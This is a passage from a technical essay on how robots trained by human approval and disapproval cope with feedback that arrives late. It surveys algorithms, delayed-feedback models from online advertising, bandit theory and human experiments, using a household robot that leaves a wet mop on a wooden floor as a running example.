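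The results are also qualitative and come from a single trainer who knew how the algorithm worked. They show that a person can use a slow trace well, but not how reliably an ordinary owner would.

### Missing the cause or diluting the blame

A short window often misses the cause, and a long one usually includes it but gives it a tiny share. Suppose a uniform window reaches back W seconds, each step lasts τ seconds, and p(W) is the proportion of disapprovals whose cause lies within the window. For any window longer than one step, the average share that goes to the true cause is:

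average share = p(W) × τ ÷ W

By this measure, doubling the window is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the proportion of causes the window includes. That is impossible once the window includes half of them. For example, if a 15-second window included 60 per cent of causes, the average share with 1.5-second steps would be 6 per cent. A 30-minute window that included 95 per cent would reduce the average share to 0.08 per cent.

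However, the average doesn't show whether some actions always get a share of zero. Those actions will never change, however often the owner objects, whereas small shares can add up over many disapprovals. A designer who cares about rare, slow damage may reasonably accept a much lower average so that the actions causing it get some share.

Uncertainty about the delay dilutes blame more than the delay's length does. If wet mops always drew a complaint after 22 to 24 minutes, a designer could set the window to cover only the steps taken 22 to 24 minutes before the complaint. The window would hold 80 steps and give the mop step 1/80 of the blame, fifteen times as much as the 30-minute window does. COACH's fixed delay d accounts for reaction time in the same way.

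The time water marks take to appear may be regular enough to design a window around, but the time the owner takes to notice them is not. A window designed for water marks would also miss a dropped glass, and a button press doesn't show which kind of damage the owner has found.

### When repetition can identify the cause

A single late disapproval isn't enough to identify the mop as the cause among the 1,200 steps in a half-hour window, but many disapprovals sometimes are, provided that the robot's behaviour varies. Suppose that every day the robot makes 1,200 random choices, each between two options, such as whether to leave the mop on the floor or in its bucket, and whether to open the curtains. The owner objects, within the window, on exactly the days when the mop was on the floor.

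An innocent choice might match the pattern of complaints by chance, with the robot taking one option on all the days with a complaint and the other on all the rest. After n days, the expected number of innocent choices that match is:

1,199 × 2 ÷ 2ⁿ

This is about 2 after 10 days and about 0.002 after 20, so three weeks of observation would be enough to identify the mop in these ideal conditions.

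An agent with a long window can use the same pattern by averaging. On days with a complaint, the robot has opened the curtains about as often as it has left them closed, so the two options receive nearly equal blame and its preference between them barely changes. Each complaint adds blame to leaving the mop on the floor but none to putting it in the bucket, so the difference between those two options keeps growing.

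COACH's policy update has this cancellation built in. The agent takes each action with probability π(s, a), so the average contribution of a choice to the trace is:

Σ π(s, a) × [∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)] = Σ ∇π(s, a) = 0

The sum runs over all the actions available in the state. It is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the parameters cannot change their total. Choices that don't affect the owner's reaction should therefore cancel out in the long run, and only the choices that do affect it should leave a lasting change. The TurtleBot version lacks this property because MacGlashan and colleagues had it adjust a preference score for each action instead of the probability.

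Real homes are unlikely to meet these conditions. A competent robot repeats itself, and TAMER agents seldom act at random. If the robot opened the curtains whenever it left the mop on the floor, and only then, the two actions would always match the complaints equally well. The owner would also have to find the mark every time and complain about nothing else. Even in the ideal case, the floor would get about ten marks in the 20 days needed to identify the cause.

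### Marking the steps before a takeover

Windows work better when the human expresses disapproval by taking over. In some robot learning, an operator watches the robot and takes control when it makes a mistake or seems about to. The takeover also demonstrates what to do instead. HG-DAgger, an early and widely used method, learns only from the demonstration. Several later methods also use the steps just before the takeover, on the assumption that something in them was wrong.

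Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, did this in a system called Sirius. Their window is the last 15 steps before each takeover, or about 2 seconds, because their operator took 2 seconds on average to react. The robot learns by imitation from a mixture of demonstrations, its own actions and the operator's corrections, and each step counts towards training with a weight of:

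w = P*(class) ÷ P(class)

P is the proportion of the data in that class of step, and P* is the proportion the designers want. Liu and colleagues set P* to one half for corrections and to zero for the steps before a takeover.

The program therefore ignores the suspect steps instead of punishing them. If the window includes a harmless step, only one training example is lost. Sirius achieved success rates 8 per cent higher in simulation and 27 per cent higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. When Liu and colleagues treated the pre-takeover steps as ordinary robot actions, performance dropped in simulation, so the window seems to help. However, each task had only one operator, and other people may react faster or slower.

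Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, used the shortest possible window. They gave −1 to the single step before a takeover and 0 to every other step, and relied on reinforcement learning to pass the penalty back to earlier steps. In their example, a safety driver brakes just before a collision. The car's mistake was getting into that situation, so teaching it to brake at the last moment would not correct the mistake.

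On a real robot arm, the method learned to insert a peg with 100 per cent success in 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95 per cent success. Its weakness showed in simulations where a program, standing in for the operator, took over at random moments instead of after poor actions. The average scores, on a scale where 100 is a reference expert, were:

| Task | Takeovers after poor actions | Takeovers at random | Imitation of demonstrations only |
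|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | 104 | 67 | 44 |
| Hopping | 109 | 91 | 65 |

Random takeovers are a rough stand-in for an owner who objects whenever they happen to find the damage. In the pen task, learning from random takeovers was worse than not using takeovers at all. It beat plain imitation in the other two tasks, though the walking scores varied a lot between runs.

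In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) labelled the 10 steps before each takeover as undesirable and trained the robot's model to make them less likely. They recorded demonstrations on the real robot at 20 actions per second, and at that rate the window lasts half a second.

Xia and colleagues' method succeeded in 48 per cent of simulated trials, compared with 40.5 per cent for the untouched model and 39.5 per cent for Sirius-style weighting. A similar method that also used the timing of takeovers, but without their extra weighting, reached 43.5 per cent, so some of the improvement came from the weighting rather than the window. On a real robot, the success rate rose from 65 to 85 per cent, but with 20 trials for each method this is a difference of only four successes.

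In two other methods, the operator judges actions that the robot has not taken yet. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a program that displays the agent's predicted path, and the operator takes over if the path ends badly. The program then assumes that the operator would make the same correction in each of the next L predicted states.

Choosing L involves much the same trade-off as choosing the length of a backward window. If L is too small, training leaves out some of the dangerous states, and if L is too large, training applies the correction in states where it is no longer right. Cai and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that the gap between the agent's performance and the human's has an upper bound that depends on both kinds of error.

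In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show an operator the robot's plans before it acts, and use no backward window. A headset displays the next 30 planned steps, or 1.5 seconds of movement, in the space around the robot. If the operator takes over, the program pairs each rejected plan with what the operator did instead from the same position. Compared with HG-DAgger, this raised average success on real robots from 44.0 to 70.3 per cent with one type of model, and from 57.8 to 76.9 per cent with another.

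The operator's own actions aren't always a good example either. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that 83 per cent of the takeovers it analysed made less progress towards the goal than an expert would have, and 30 per cent left the robot worse off by the paper's measure. This matters for a method such as Sirius, in which corrections make up half of the weighted training data.

The longest backward window among these methods is Sirius's 2 seconds, and the mop example would need one almost 700 times as long. Short windows are enough for these methods because the operator, like TAMER's trainer, is watching the whole time. An owner who finds the mark 23 minutes later is too late to take over. Sirius also treats any step that isn't closely followed by a takeover as an ordinary robot action and keeps imitating it. If nobody was watching when the robot left the mop on the floor, that step would become another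 example to imitate.

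## What the agent learns when blame falls on the wrong action

A disapproval that misses its cause usually lands on something else, so the agent can learn two wrong lessons from one button press: that leaving the mop on the floor is acceptable, and that opening the curtains is not. Late signals can go astray in five ways, sometimes several at once:

| Error | Example | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
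| The cause goes unpunished | The signal arrives after the mop step has left the credit window | Nothing about the mop, so it keeps leaving it out |
| An innocent action takes the blame | The owner finds the mark while the robot is washing up | To avoid washing up |
| An action that reveals or repairs the damage takes the blame | The mop hides the mark until the robot picks it up | To leave the mop where it is |
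| The cause keeps the approval it earned at the time | The owner praises the clean floor just as the robot puts down the mop | To leave the mop out more often |
| A signal from one episode counts against another | The owner finds yesterday's mark as the robot puts today's mop in its bucket | To stop using the bucket |

Blaming an action that reveals or repairs damage is probably worse than blaming washing up, because it discourages behaviour that lets the owner find the damage or keeps the damage from spreading.

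Assigning a signal to the wrong episode can teach the agent to make the same mistake more often. Suppose an algorithm spreads each signal over the whole current episode, the owner always finds a mark the day after it forms, and the robot leaves the mop out every other day. Every complaint then arrives on a day when the robot used the bucket, so the robot learns to avoid the bucket and leaves the mop out more often. If it chose at random each day, complaints would fall equally on both choices and teach it nothing about either. If it left the mop out every day, the blame would be correct, because a complaint about yesterday's mop would arrive on a day with the same mistake.

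### How the curtains take the blame

Suppose the robot runs 100 episodes of a simplified day in which it mops, opens the curtains and later waters the plants. It has no preference yet about where to put the mop, so it leaves it on the floor in 50 episodes, forming a mark each time, and puts it in the bucket in the other 50. The owner finds 40 of the 50 marks, 30 as the curtains open and 10 while the robot waters the plants, and presses the "bad" button once for each.

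With a short credit window, each signal goes to whatever the robot is doing at the time:

| Action | Times performed | Disapprovals it caused | Disapprovals it receives | Average signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the mop on the floor | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Putting the mop in the bucket | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening the curtains | 100 | 0 | 30 | −0.3 |
| Watering the plants | 100 | 0 | 10 | −0.1 |

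Correct attribution would give leaving the mop out an average of −0.8 and everything else an average of 0.

These averages count silence as zero. A program that updates only after signals would receive only disapproval for the two innocent chores, so its predictions for them would fall towards −1. In both cases, a myopic agent stops doing the chore because it predicts a value below 0 for doing it and 0 for not doing it.

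Suppose it gives up the curtains first. While it was still opening them, the owner missed 20 marks at the curtains and found half of those during plant watering. If the owner now finds half of all 50 marks that way, disapprovals fall from 40 to 25. If watering reveals only the same 10 marks as before, they fall to 10. Watering then takes all the blame, so the robot gives that up too:

| Behaviour | Marks per 100 episodes | Disapprovals per 100 episodes |
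|---|---|---|
| Opens the curtains and waters the plants | 50 | 40 |
| Leaves the curtains shut but waters the plants | 50 | 10 to 25 |
| Does neither | 50 | 0, if nothing else leads the owner to the marks |

The floor is no better off, the house is dark, and the plants will wilt in a couple of weeks, which is a new side effect of the training. Someone who judged the training by the number of complaints would still conclude that it had worked. The robot can produce this result by avoiding actions that have tended to come just before disapproval, without any intention to hide the damage.

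Approval at the wrong moment would make things worse. If the owner praised the robot for finishing quickly in 10 of the 50 episodes when it left the mop out, and never when it took the mop to the bucket, leaving the mop out would average +0.2. The robot would then leave it out every time, doubling the number of marks to 100.

Praise for a chore can also offset the blame it wrongly receives. If an owner who likes daylight praised the robot for opening the curtains in more than 30 of the 100 episodes, that average would stay above zero. Misplaced blame therefore most affects chores that people take for granted and rarely praise.

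### When more data helps

Opening the curtains gets blamed because it lets the owner see the floor. Suppose instead that the owner finds the 40 marks at moments unrelated to the robot's behaviour, and that the robot divides its time equally between 20 activities, including standing still. Each activity gets about two disapprovals per 100 episodes, give or take one or two by chance. Each activity's average falls by about 0.02, which hardly affects the robot's preferences.

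More episodes would shrink the remaining differences. After 10,000 episodes, each activity has about 200 disapprovals, give or take 14, so chance differences between the averages are about a tenth of what they were after 100 episodes.

In the curtain example, more data reinforces the error. The average of −0.3 has a standard error of about 0.05 after 100 episodes and 0.005 after 10,000, so the estimate becomes more precise. It correctly measures how often disapproval arrives as the curtains open, but it doesn't measure whether opening them damages the floor. A TAMER agent wouldn't collect this extra data, because it would stop opening the curtains early on, and its prediction for opening them would then stay negative.

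Random noticing doesn't teach the robot about the mop either, since that step still lies outside the window.

A window that covers the whole episode would correct this if the robot varied its behaviour and the owner found each mark the same day. Suppose the robot chooses at random where to put the mop and, separately, whether to open the curtains. Disapproval would follow 50 to 65 per cent of the episodes in which it left the mop out, depending on how many marks the owner finds with the curtains shut, and none of those in which it used the bucket. Opening the curtains would still get some blame, because it causes complaints even though it doesn't cause marks. Disapproval would follow 40 per cent of episodes with the curtains open and only 10 to 25 per cent with them shut. Once the robot always used the bucket, the complaints would stop, and new episodes would add no more blame for opening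 the curtains.

### Misattributed signals on the robot Nexi

Misattribution occurred with delays of around a second when Knox and colleagues used TAMER to train the robot Nexi in their 2013 study. They taught it five ways of moving in relation to an object the trainer could carry around, such as going up to it or turning away from it. With each action, Nexi could move forward or stay still for 1.5 seconds, or turn left or right for 2.5 seconds.

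Whenever Nexi changed actions, the new movement became visible only after a lag. During that lag, the trainer was still watching the old action while the program had already recorded the new one. Knox and colleagues don't give the length of the lag, but suppose it was half a second. Nexi switches from moving forward to turning, and the trainer disapproves of the last bit of forward movement, pressing the button 0.4 seconds after seeing it. The signal arrives 0.9 seconds after the program recorded the start of the turn. TAMER's window covers 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the signal, which is entirely within the recorded turn, so the turn gets all the blame, even if it was what the trainer wanted.

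Knox and colleagues chose the long action times to give the trainer enough visible movement to respond to. They also made Nexi repeat its previous action whenever several actions had equal predictions, to reduce changes that could confuse the trainer. To limit the damage from mistaken signals, the program averaged the labels of several similar past situations, using more of them as data accumulated. It also pulled its predictions towards zero so that a few strong disapprovals early on wouldn't make Nexi avoid an action completely. Averaging works well against occasional slips, but it would not help the curtains, since the average of many labels would still be negative.

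Nearly all the failed sessions resulted from a mismatch between what the robot was doing or sensing and what the trainer believed it was doing or sensing. The most common cause was lost tracking of the object, not the lag. When the object moved out of range of the infrared camera system, the program kept using its last known position. The trainer, unaware of this, kept judging Nexi's movements by the object's actual position. The program might then match a signal to the right moment and action but record the wrong situation, and no change to the delay density could correct that error.

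After the researchers added an alarm that sounded when the cameras lost the object, the trainer taught the remaining four behaviours in consecutive sessions. Each took between 4.7 and 9.5 minutes of active training, compared with 27.3 minutes for the one behaviour taught before the alarm. The trainer had also had another half-day of practice by then and was using a better strategy, so the improvement can't be credited to the alarm alone. The only trainer was the study's first author, and the paper doesn't report how many sessions failed or how many signals were misattributed. The study is good evidence that mismatches of this kind can stop training from working, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

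Trainers watched the agent live in the Nexi, Tetris, Mountain Car, Bowling and TurtleBot experiments. None of these experiments tested disapproval that arrived minutes late.

### What silence means in the meantime

Until a late complaint arrives, the agent receives no feedback. The 2009 version of TAMER ignores this silence, while other programs treat it as a neutral score of zero or as information about what the trainer thinks.

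Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, took the last approach with an algorithm called SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning). Some trainers reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, in which case silence is a bad sign. Others punish mistakes and ignore correct actions, in which case silence is a good sign. SABL estimates the probability that an action was right from how likely each response would be:

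P(silence, if the action was right) = (1 − ε) × μ₊ + ε × μ₋

P(silence, if the action was wrong) = ε × μ₊ + (1 − ε) × μ₋

Here ε is the chance that the trainer misjudges the action, μ₊ is the chance of staying silent after judging it right, and μ₋ is the chance of staying silent after judging it wrong. Suppose there are two options, each with a 50 per cent chance of being the right one, and ε is 0.2. A single silence then has the following effect:

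| Trainer's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence if right | Silence if wrong | Chance that the action was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 26% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 74% |

Some of these habits are much more common than others. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, classified 227 training sessions. The trainer mostly rewarded in 125 of them, usually responded to both right and wrong actions in 93, mostly punished in 6, and rarely responded in 3.

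The original experiments asked people to teach an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield, with a new rat every two seconds. In the first study, SABL learned a completely correct policy in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 per cent for a learner similar to TAMER, which ignored silence, and 19 per cent for one that counted silence as zero. The researchers had set SABL to assume a trainer who responds to nearly everything, so it learned nothing from silence. Its advantage must have come from how it interpreted explicit signals, and is not evidence that silence is useful.

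The second study, a better test, compared ordinary SABL with I-SABL, a version that infers the trainer's habit from the signals received so far. I-SABL learned the complete policy in 50 per cent of sessions and ordinary SABL in 23 per cent. Many of these trainers had experience with real dogs and tended to reward good behaviour and ignore mistakes, so the absence of a signal was more informative.

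SABL assumes that feedback depends only on the latest observation and action, and therefore that the trainer has seen and judged that action. This could make it worse than TAMER at handling late disapproval. A busy owner who presses a button only to complain has the "mostly punishes" habit, so SABL treats the owner's silence as approval. If the robot leaves the mop out three times while the owner is in another room, the three silences raise SABL's estimate of the chance that leaving it out is right from 50 to 96 per cent. TAMER would learn nothing from the silences, which is better here.

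Silence is even harder to interpret because trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, cite the chat agent Cobot, which received less and less feedback even though it was learning its users' preferences. MacGlashan and colleagues note that such a decline may mean trainers have adjusted to the agent's improvement, but that fatigue could also explain it.

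Designers can remove part of the ambiguity by agreeing with trainers in advance on what silence means. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which telling trainers how the agent would interpret their silence changed what they meant by it. They also mention another method that allows for inattentive trainers. Instructions would help when an owner sees the mop and says nothing, but they can't make silence informative before the owner has had a chance to see the damage.

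### Correcting for complaints that have not arrived

Online advertising has a similar problem. Advertisers want to predict which clicks will lead to a purchase, but the purchase may come up to a month after the user saw the advertisement, so a recent click without a purchase may still lead to one. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) adds a second model that predicts the delay. The longer a click has gone without a purchase, the more confidently the program can treat it as a failure.

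The same calculation works for disapproval. Let p be the proportion of similar actions that eventually draw disapproval, and let s(e) be the proportion of those disapprovals that take longer than time e to arrive. After a silence of length e, the probability that disapproval is still on its way is:

p × s(e) ÷ [1 − p + p × s(e)]

Suppose that 20 per cent of such actions eventually draw disapproval, and that the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 minutes, so that s(e) = exp(−e ÷ 60). After 10 minutes, 85 per cent of the eventual disapprovals have yet to arrive, and the probability is:

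0.169 ÷ (0.8 + 0.169) = 17.5 per cent

Ten minutes of silence is therefore very weak evidence that the action was harmless. The probability is 8.4 per cent after an hour and 1.2 per cent after three hours.

A program can use these probabilities as training weights. After 10 minutes of silence, it would treat the action as 17.5 per cent disapproved and 82.5 per cent harmless, and revise the weights as time passed. It usually has to estimate p and the delays from the same data, so it alternates between using its current estimates to calculate how likely each silent case is to end in disapproval and using those probabilities to improve the estimates.

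The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of delays. In *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) point out that real purchase delays often don't follow an exponential distribution and tend to be periodic. Household complaints may well be periodic too, because people go out to work and come home. Suppose half of the eventual disapprovals follow the exponential curve above, and the other half take at least 24 hours because the owner is away. After three hours without disapproval, the probability that it is still to come is 11.6 per cent, almost ten times the earlier figure.

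Yoshikawa and Imai learn the shape of the delay distribution from data. Their model places points along the time axis and learns how much each one raises the purchase rate around that time. These contributions can vary with the user and the advertisement. On a real dataset, the model predicted purchases better than the exponential model. A household version could learn separate delays for disapproval of a broken glass and of a water mark, but it would need many examples of each.

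Waiting for the complaint before training avoids guesswork, but the household robot marks more floors in the meantime. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) describes a trade-off between waiting, which leaves the model out of date, and training at once, which mislabels some cases as negative.

An agent can train at once and correct the labels later. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes a system by Ktena and colleagues that first labels every case negative, then adds a second copy with a positive label if a purchase follows. If 20 of 100 actions eventually draw disapproval, this method produces 120 training examples, of which 20, or 16.7 per cent, are marked as disapproved. When the proportion in the data is b, the true proportion is b ÷ (1 − b), which here gives 20 per cent. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Delayed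 Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, instead train a separate model to correct the negative labels. They prove that the corrected training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss with the true labels.

Two problems remain in the mop example. The owner never found 10 of the 50 marks, and actions whose damage nobody finds look harmless however long the program waits. More seriously, nothing links a button press to the action that prompted it, whereas an advertising log records each purchase in the same row as the click that led to it. The program therefore wouldn't know which earlier action the owner disapproved of.

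### Bandits with delayed, anonymous feedback

Some theoretical work on bandit problems deals with signals that arrive late and carry no record of which choice caused them. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options. Each option has its own average reward, which the learner can discover only by trying it. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses by not choosing the best option every time.

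Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, analysed a version in which each reward arrives after a random delay. In each round the learner sees only the sum of the rewards arriving at that moment, with no indication of which earlier choices produced them. They proved that this need not be much harder than having every reward labelled with its cause. With K options, T rounds and a mean delay of E[τ] rounds, the worst-case regret grows no faster than:

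| What the learner sees | Upper bound on regret, apart from constant factors |
|---|---|
| Immediate rewards | √(K × T × log T) |
| Delayed rewards, each labelled with its option | √(K × T × log T) + K × E[τ] |
| Delayed, unlabelled sums of rewards | √(K × T × log K) + K × E[τ] |

The last bound requires that the learner be given the mean delay and an upper limit on the delay that is not too large. If it is given only the mean, the delay term grows by a factor of log T. In both cases, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as T increases.

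The algorithm achieves this by changing its behaviour rarely:

1. It uses each remaining option for a long, unbroken run and averages the rewards that arrive during the run.
2. It drops any option whose average falls short of the best by more than a set tolerance.
3. It halves the tolerance.
4. It uses one of the remaining options for a while and ignores the rewards that arrive, which limits how far delayed rewards from earlier runs can distort the next comparison.
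5. It starts again with the options that are left.

Long runs work because most of the rewards that arrive during a run also come from it. On average, rewards that spill over between runs distort a run's total reward by no more than the mean delay. If the mean delay is one day, the total for a 30-day run is off by at most about one complaint, and doubling the run's length halves the effect on its average reward.

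The household robot could apply this to the mop and the curtains together, by keeping to each combination for 30 days. The rates from the earlier example give these expected numbers of complaints:

| | Curtains open | Curtains shut |
|---|---|---|
| Mop on the floor | 24 | 6 to 15 |
| Mop in the bucket | 0 | 0 |

The bucket is clearly better, and the robot has no reason to keep the curtains shut once it uses the bucket. The robot gets this right without assigning any complaint to a particular step, but the test leaves 60 marks on the floor.

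The guarantees depend on assumptions that a home may not meet. Pike-Burke and colleagues assume that the delay distribution is the same for every option, but shutting the curtains makes the owner notice marks later or not at all. If the owner found no marks with the curtains shut, leaving the mop out in the dark would score zero, the same as the two combinations with the bucket, and the algorithm could settle on any of the three. The designer must also know the mean delay or an upper bound on it, which is difficult when the time the owner takes to notice is unpredictable.

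The learner must also be able to choose its own runs. Pike-Burke and colleagues say that assigning credit would be "hopeless" for a passive learner without further information about how the data arose. A program that had only a record of the robot's normal days, and could not control what the robot did, would be such a learner.

Their simulations also suggest that learning can be slow. They compared two options with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 over 250,000 rounds, repeating each experiment 200 times. As the theory predicts, regret stayed within a constant factor of the regret of an algorithm that knew which option each reward came from. But with exponential delays averaging 50 rounds, the version that used the variance of the delay eliminated the worse option only near the end. If each round were a day, that would take almost 700 years. The agent would detect the much larger difference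 between the mop and the bucket far sooner, but it might not learn so quickly about a side effect that draws only occasional complaints.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2019) allows the reward from one choice to arrive in pieces over several rounds, as when an owner complains more than once about the same mark. Its analysis still assumes that the learner knows the limit on the delay.

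*Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (2023) describes an algorithm that doesn't need to know the delays in advance and allows them to be "non-oblivious", which normally means that they can depend on the learner's earlier choices. That seems closer to the curtain problem, provided that shutting the curtains postpones discovery instead of preventing it. The tradeoff is a weaker regret bound, which grows with T to the power of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Over a million rounds, those factors are 10,000 and 1,000.

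*Stochastic Submodular Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Bandit Feedback* (2023) notes that all the work it covers on this kind of feedback, including its own, relies on repeating actions often enough to get useful information. Such repetition is practical for two habits but not for many. Ten yes-or-no habits have 1,024 combinations, and trying each for 30 days would take 84 years. Testing the habits one at a time would take 600 days but could miss damage that occurs only when two are combined.

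## What the person means to blame

The methods described so far try to work out which steps an owner's disapproval refers to, and they mostly assume the owner objects to something the robot did. Knox and Stone made the narrowest assumption in TAMER, that each signal concerns exactly one state and action. An owner who finds a mark on the floor may be objecting to something broader, or may not know what caused the mark.

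### Four meanings of one button press

When the owner sees the water mark and presses "bad", the press could have any of these meanings:

| Target of the disapproval | What the owner might say | What the robot should change |
|---|---|---|
| An action | "Don't leave a wet mop on bare wood." | Where it puts the mop |
| The resulting state | "There's a mark on my floor." | Anything it does that marks floors |
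| A course of conduct | "You rush the mopping and never clear up properly." | How it does the whole chore |
| The agent in general | "I don't trust this robot." | Perhaps nothing specific, though the owner may want it to do less unsupervised |

The robot receives the same −1 in every case, but the right way to divide it depends on what the owner objects to. If the owner objects to the robot leaving the mop, the step in which it did so should get all the blame. If the owner objects to the way the robot mops, and mopping takes 10 minutes, the blame should be spread over about 400 steps, and a method that assigned it all to one step would be wrong.

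An agent that takes the action with the highest predicted signal has difficulty learning from general distrust. Lowering every prediction by the same amount would not change the ranking of the actions or the robot's behaviour. If the program instead applied the disapproval to the latest action, an owner who was thinking of returning the robot to the shop might accidentally teach it to stop opening the curtains.

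Disapproval of a state doesn't identify an action. The owner can dislike the mark without knowing whether the water came from the mop, an overfilled plant pot or a guest's umbrella. *Information Uncertainty Influences Learning Strategy from Sequentially Delayed Rewards* (Maulhardt, 2023) compares this kind of problem to a compliment on a dinner. The cook knows what to repeat if the guest praises a particular ingredient, but has to guess which parts the guest enjoyed if the praise is for the whole meal.

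### How an agent's record changes the feedback

People's reactions to an action also depend on what they have come to expect. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this in an online experiment before they built the COACH algorithm. They asked participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, participants set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

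The dog wasn't really learning. The experimenters told participants that earlier training had left it "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and programmed its first two runs to match. On the third run, every dog behaved in the "alright" way, avoiding the green squares but taking a longer route than necessary. The first step of that run was therefore the same for everyone, but the feedback was not:

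| The dog's first two runs | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked straight through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright: avoided them by a longer route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

The "bad" group differed reliably from each of the others, while the "alright" and "good" groups did not differ reliably from each other. Responses varied widely within every group, with standard deviations of more than 20 points. The experiment changed both what participants saw and what the experimenters told them about the dog, so it can't separate the effect of experience from that of reputation. This distinction may not matter much for a robot's owner, who has both.

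MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the value of taking action a in state s, including what follows, and V is the average value of what the agent usually does there. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse the action is than what the agent usually does. Suppose leaving the mop on bare wood has a value of −10, leaving it on tiles −2, and putting it in the bucket 0. If the robot nearly always leaves the mop on wood, leaving it on tiles has an advantage of about +8 and earns praise, but if it nearly always uses the bucket, the same action has an advantage of about −2 and earns disapproval.

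The model only partly fits the dog experiment. It predicts a signal near zero when a dog repeats its usual behaviour, but people who had already watched two "alright" runs gave clearly negative feedback to the third. They may have been losing patience with a dog that wasn't improving.

When disapproval comes late, the owner's opinion of the robot's record can affect the signal more. An owner may ignore the first mark in a year, but press the button three times on finding the third mark in a week. If each press counts as −1, the third incident gets a label of −3 and the first gets nothing, although the robot did the same thing and caused the same damage each time. The owner might have meant "you keep doing this", in which case the three presses apply to all the incidents in that week.

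The owner may also be wrong about the robot's record. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers must estimate an agent's policy by watching it. An owner who was out of the room can only go by the damage they find, and on days when the robot put the mop in the bucket there is no damage to find. They may believe that the robot always leaves the mop out when it does so only half the time.

### How well people assign credit themselves

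A button press can single out the right action only if the owner has already worked out which action caused the side effect. Experiments on people learning from delayed results give some idea of how hard this is.

Walsh and Anderson (2011), in *Learning from delayed feedback*, had 13 students make two quick choices in a row, each between two letters, and told them only after the second whether they had earned a point. The right first letter was followed equally often by a "good" symbol or a "bad" one, while the wrong letter was always followed by the bad symbol. The right second letter then earned a point 80 per cent of the time after the good symbol and 20 per cent of the time after the bad one.

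For someone who always gets the second choice right, the right first letter is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 points on average, and the wrong one 0.2. Over 800 trials, accuracy followed the size of such differences:

| Choice | Average points lost by choosing wrongly | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Second letter, after the good symbol | 0.8 | 91% |
| First letter | 0.3 | 81% |
| Second letter, after the bad symbol | 0.2 | 73% |

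The delay therefore didn't make the first choice the hardest one. In electrical recordings from the scalp, a brain response that normally follows bad results also appeared after the bad symbol, before the student had lost anything, although this was clear only in the second half of each block of trials. The students had apparently learned what the symbol was likely to lead to, so they could judge their first choice by the symbol without waiting for the points. For all but two students, computer models of their choices also fitted better with an eligibility trace.

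The robot's owner has a similar intermediate clue only if they see the wet mop on the floor. If the mark is the first thing they see, they have to trace it directly back to the mop.

Maulhardt's experiment was harder, because participants made other choices while they waited for a reward. The 142 participants repeatedly chose between two of eight objects, whose values drifted over time. Four objects paid out immediately and four paid out two choices later. Participants knew the length of the delay but had to learn which objects it applied to. In one session the screen showed the immediate and delayed rewards separately. In another it showed only their total, so a delayed 2 and an immediate 5 appeared as 7.

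Participants picked the more valuable object 68 per cent of the time with separate rewards and 64 per cent with totals, where guessing would give 50. Maulhardt modelled their choices as a mixture of two strategies. One, which Maulhardt calls tabular, credits only the current choice and the one made two choices earlier. The other resembles an eligibility trace and also gives some credit to the unrelated choice in between. In the first session, people who saw separate rewards relied more on the tabular strategy than people who saw totals. In the second session, there was no reliable difference. In a later article on the experiment, Maulhardt adds that the tabular model predicted the choices of people who saw separate rewards better than the trace model did.

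Clearer feedback helped by only four percentage points, among people who already knew how long the delay was. The instructions were also difficult. Participants averaged 56 per cent on four questions about them and received further explanation when they made a mistake.

Two other studies suggest that designers shouldn't expect all owners to assign credit in the same way. Hirata, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses*, used a task rather like the mop and curtains. Choosing a certain picture produced a reward only in a later trial, whatever the person chose in that trial. People's responses varied.

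In *Credit Assignment*, Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez compared people with several learning models in a navigation task with delayed feedback. A model that gave every decision equal credit came closest to human performance. Models that used temporal-difference learning, which updates the value of each step from the value of the next, started more slowly than people but eventually did better. None of the models fully explained how people learned, partly because people brought their own strategies and explored less. A model can match people's scores without reasoning as they do, but if owners do spread credit equally, a bad rating at the end of the day may be a judgement on the whole day.

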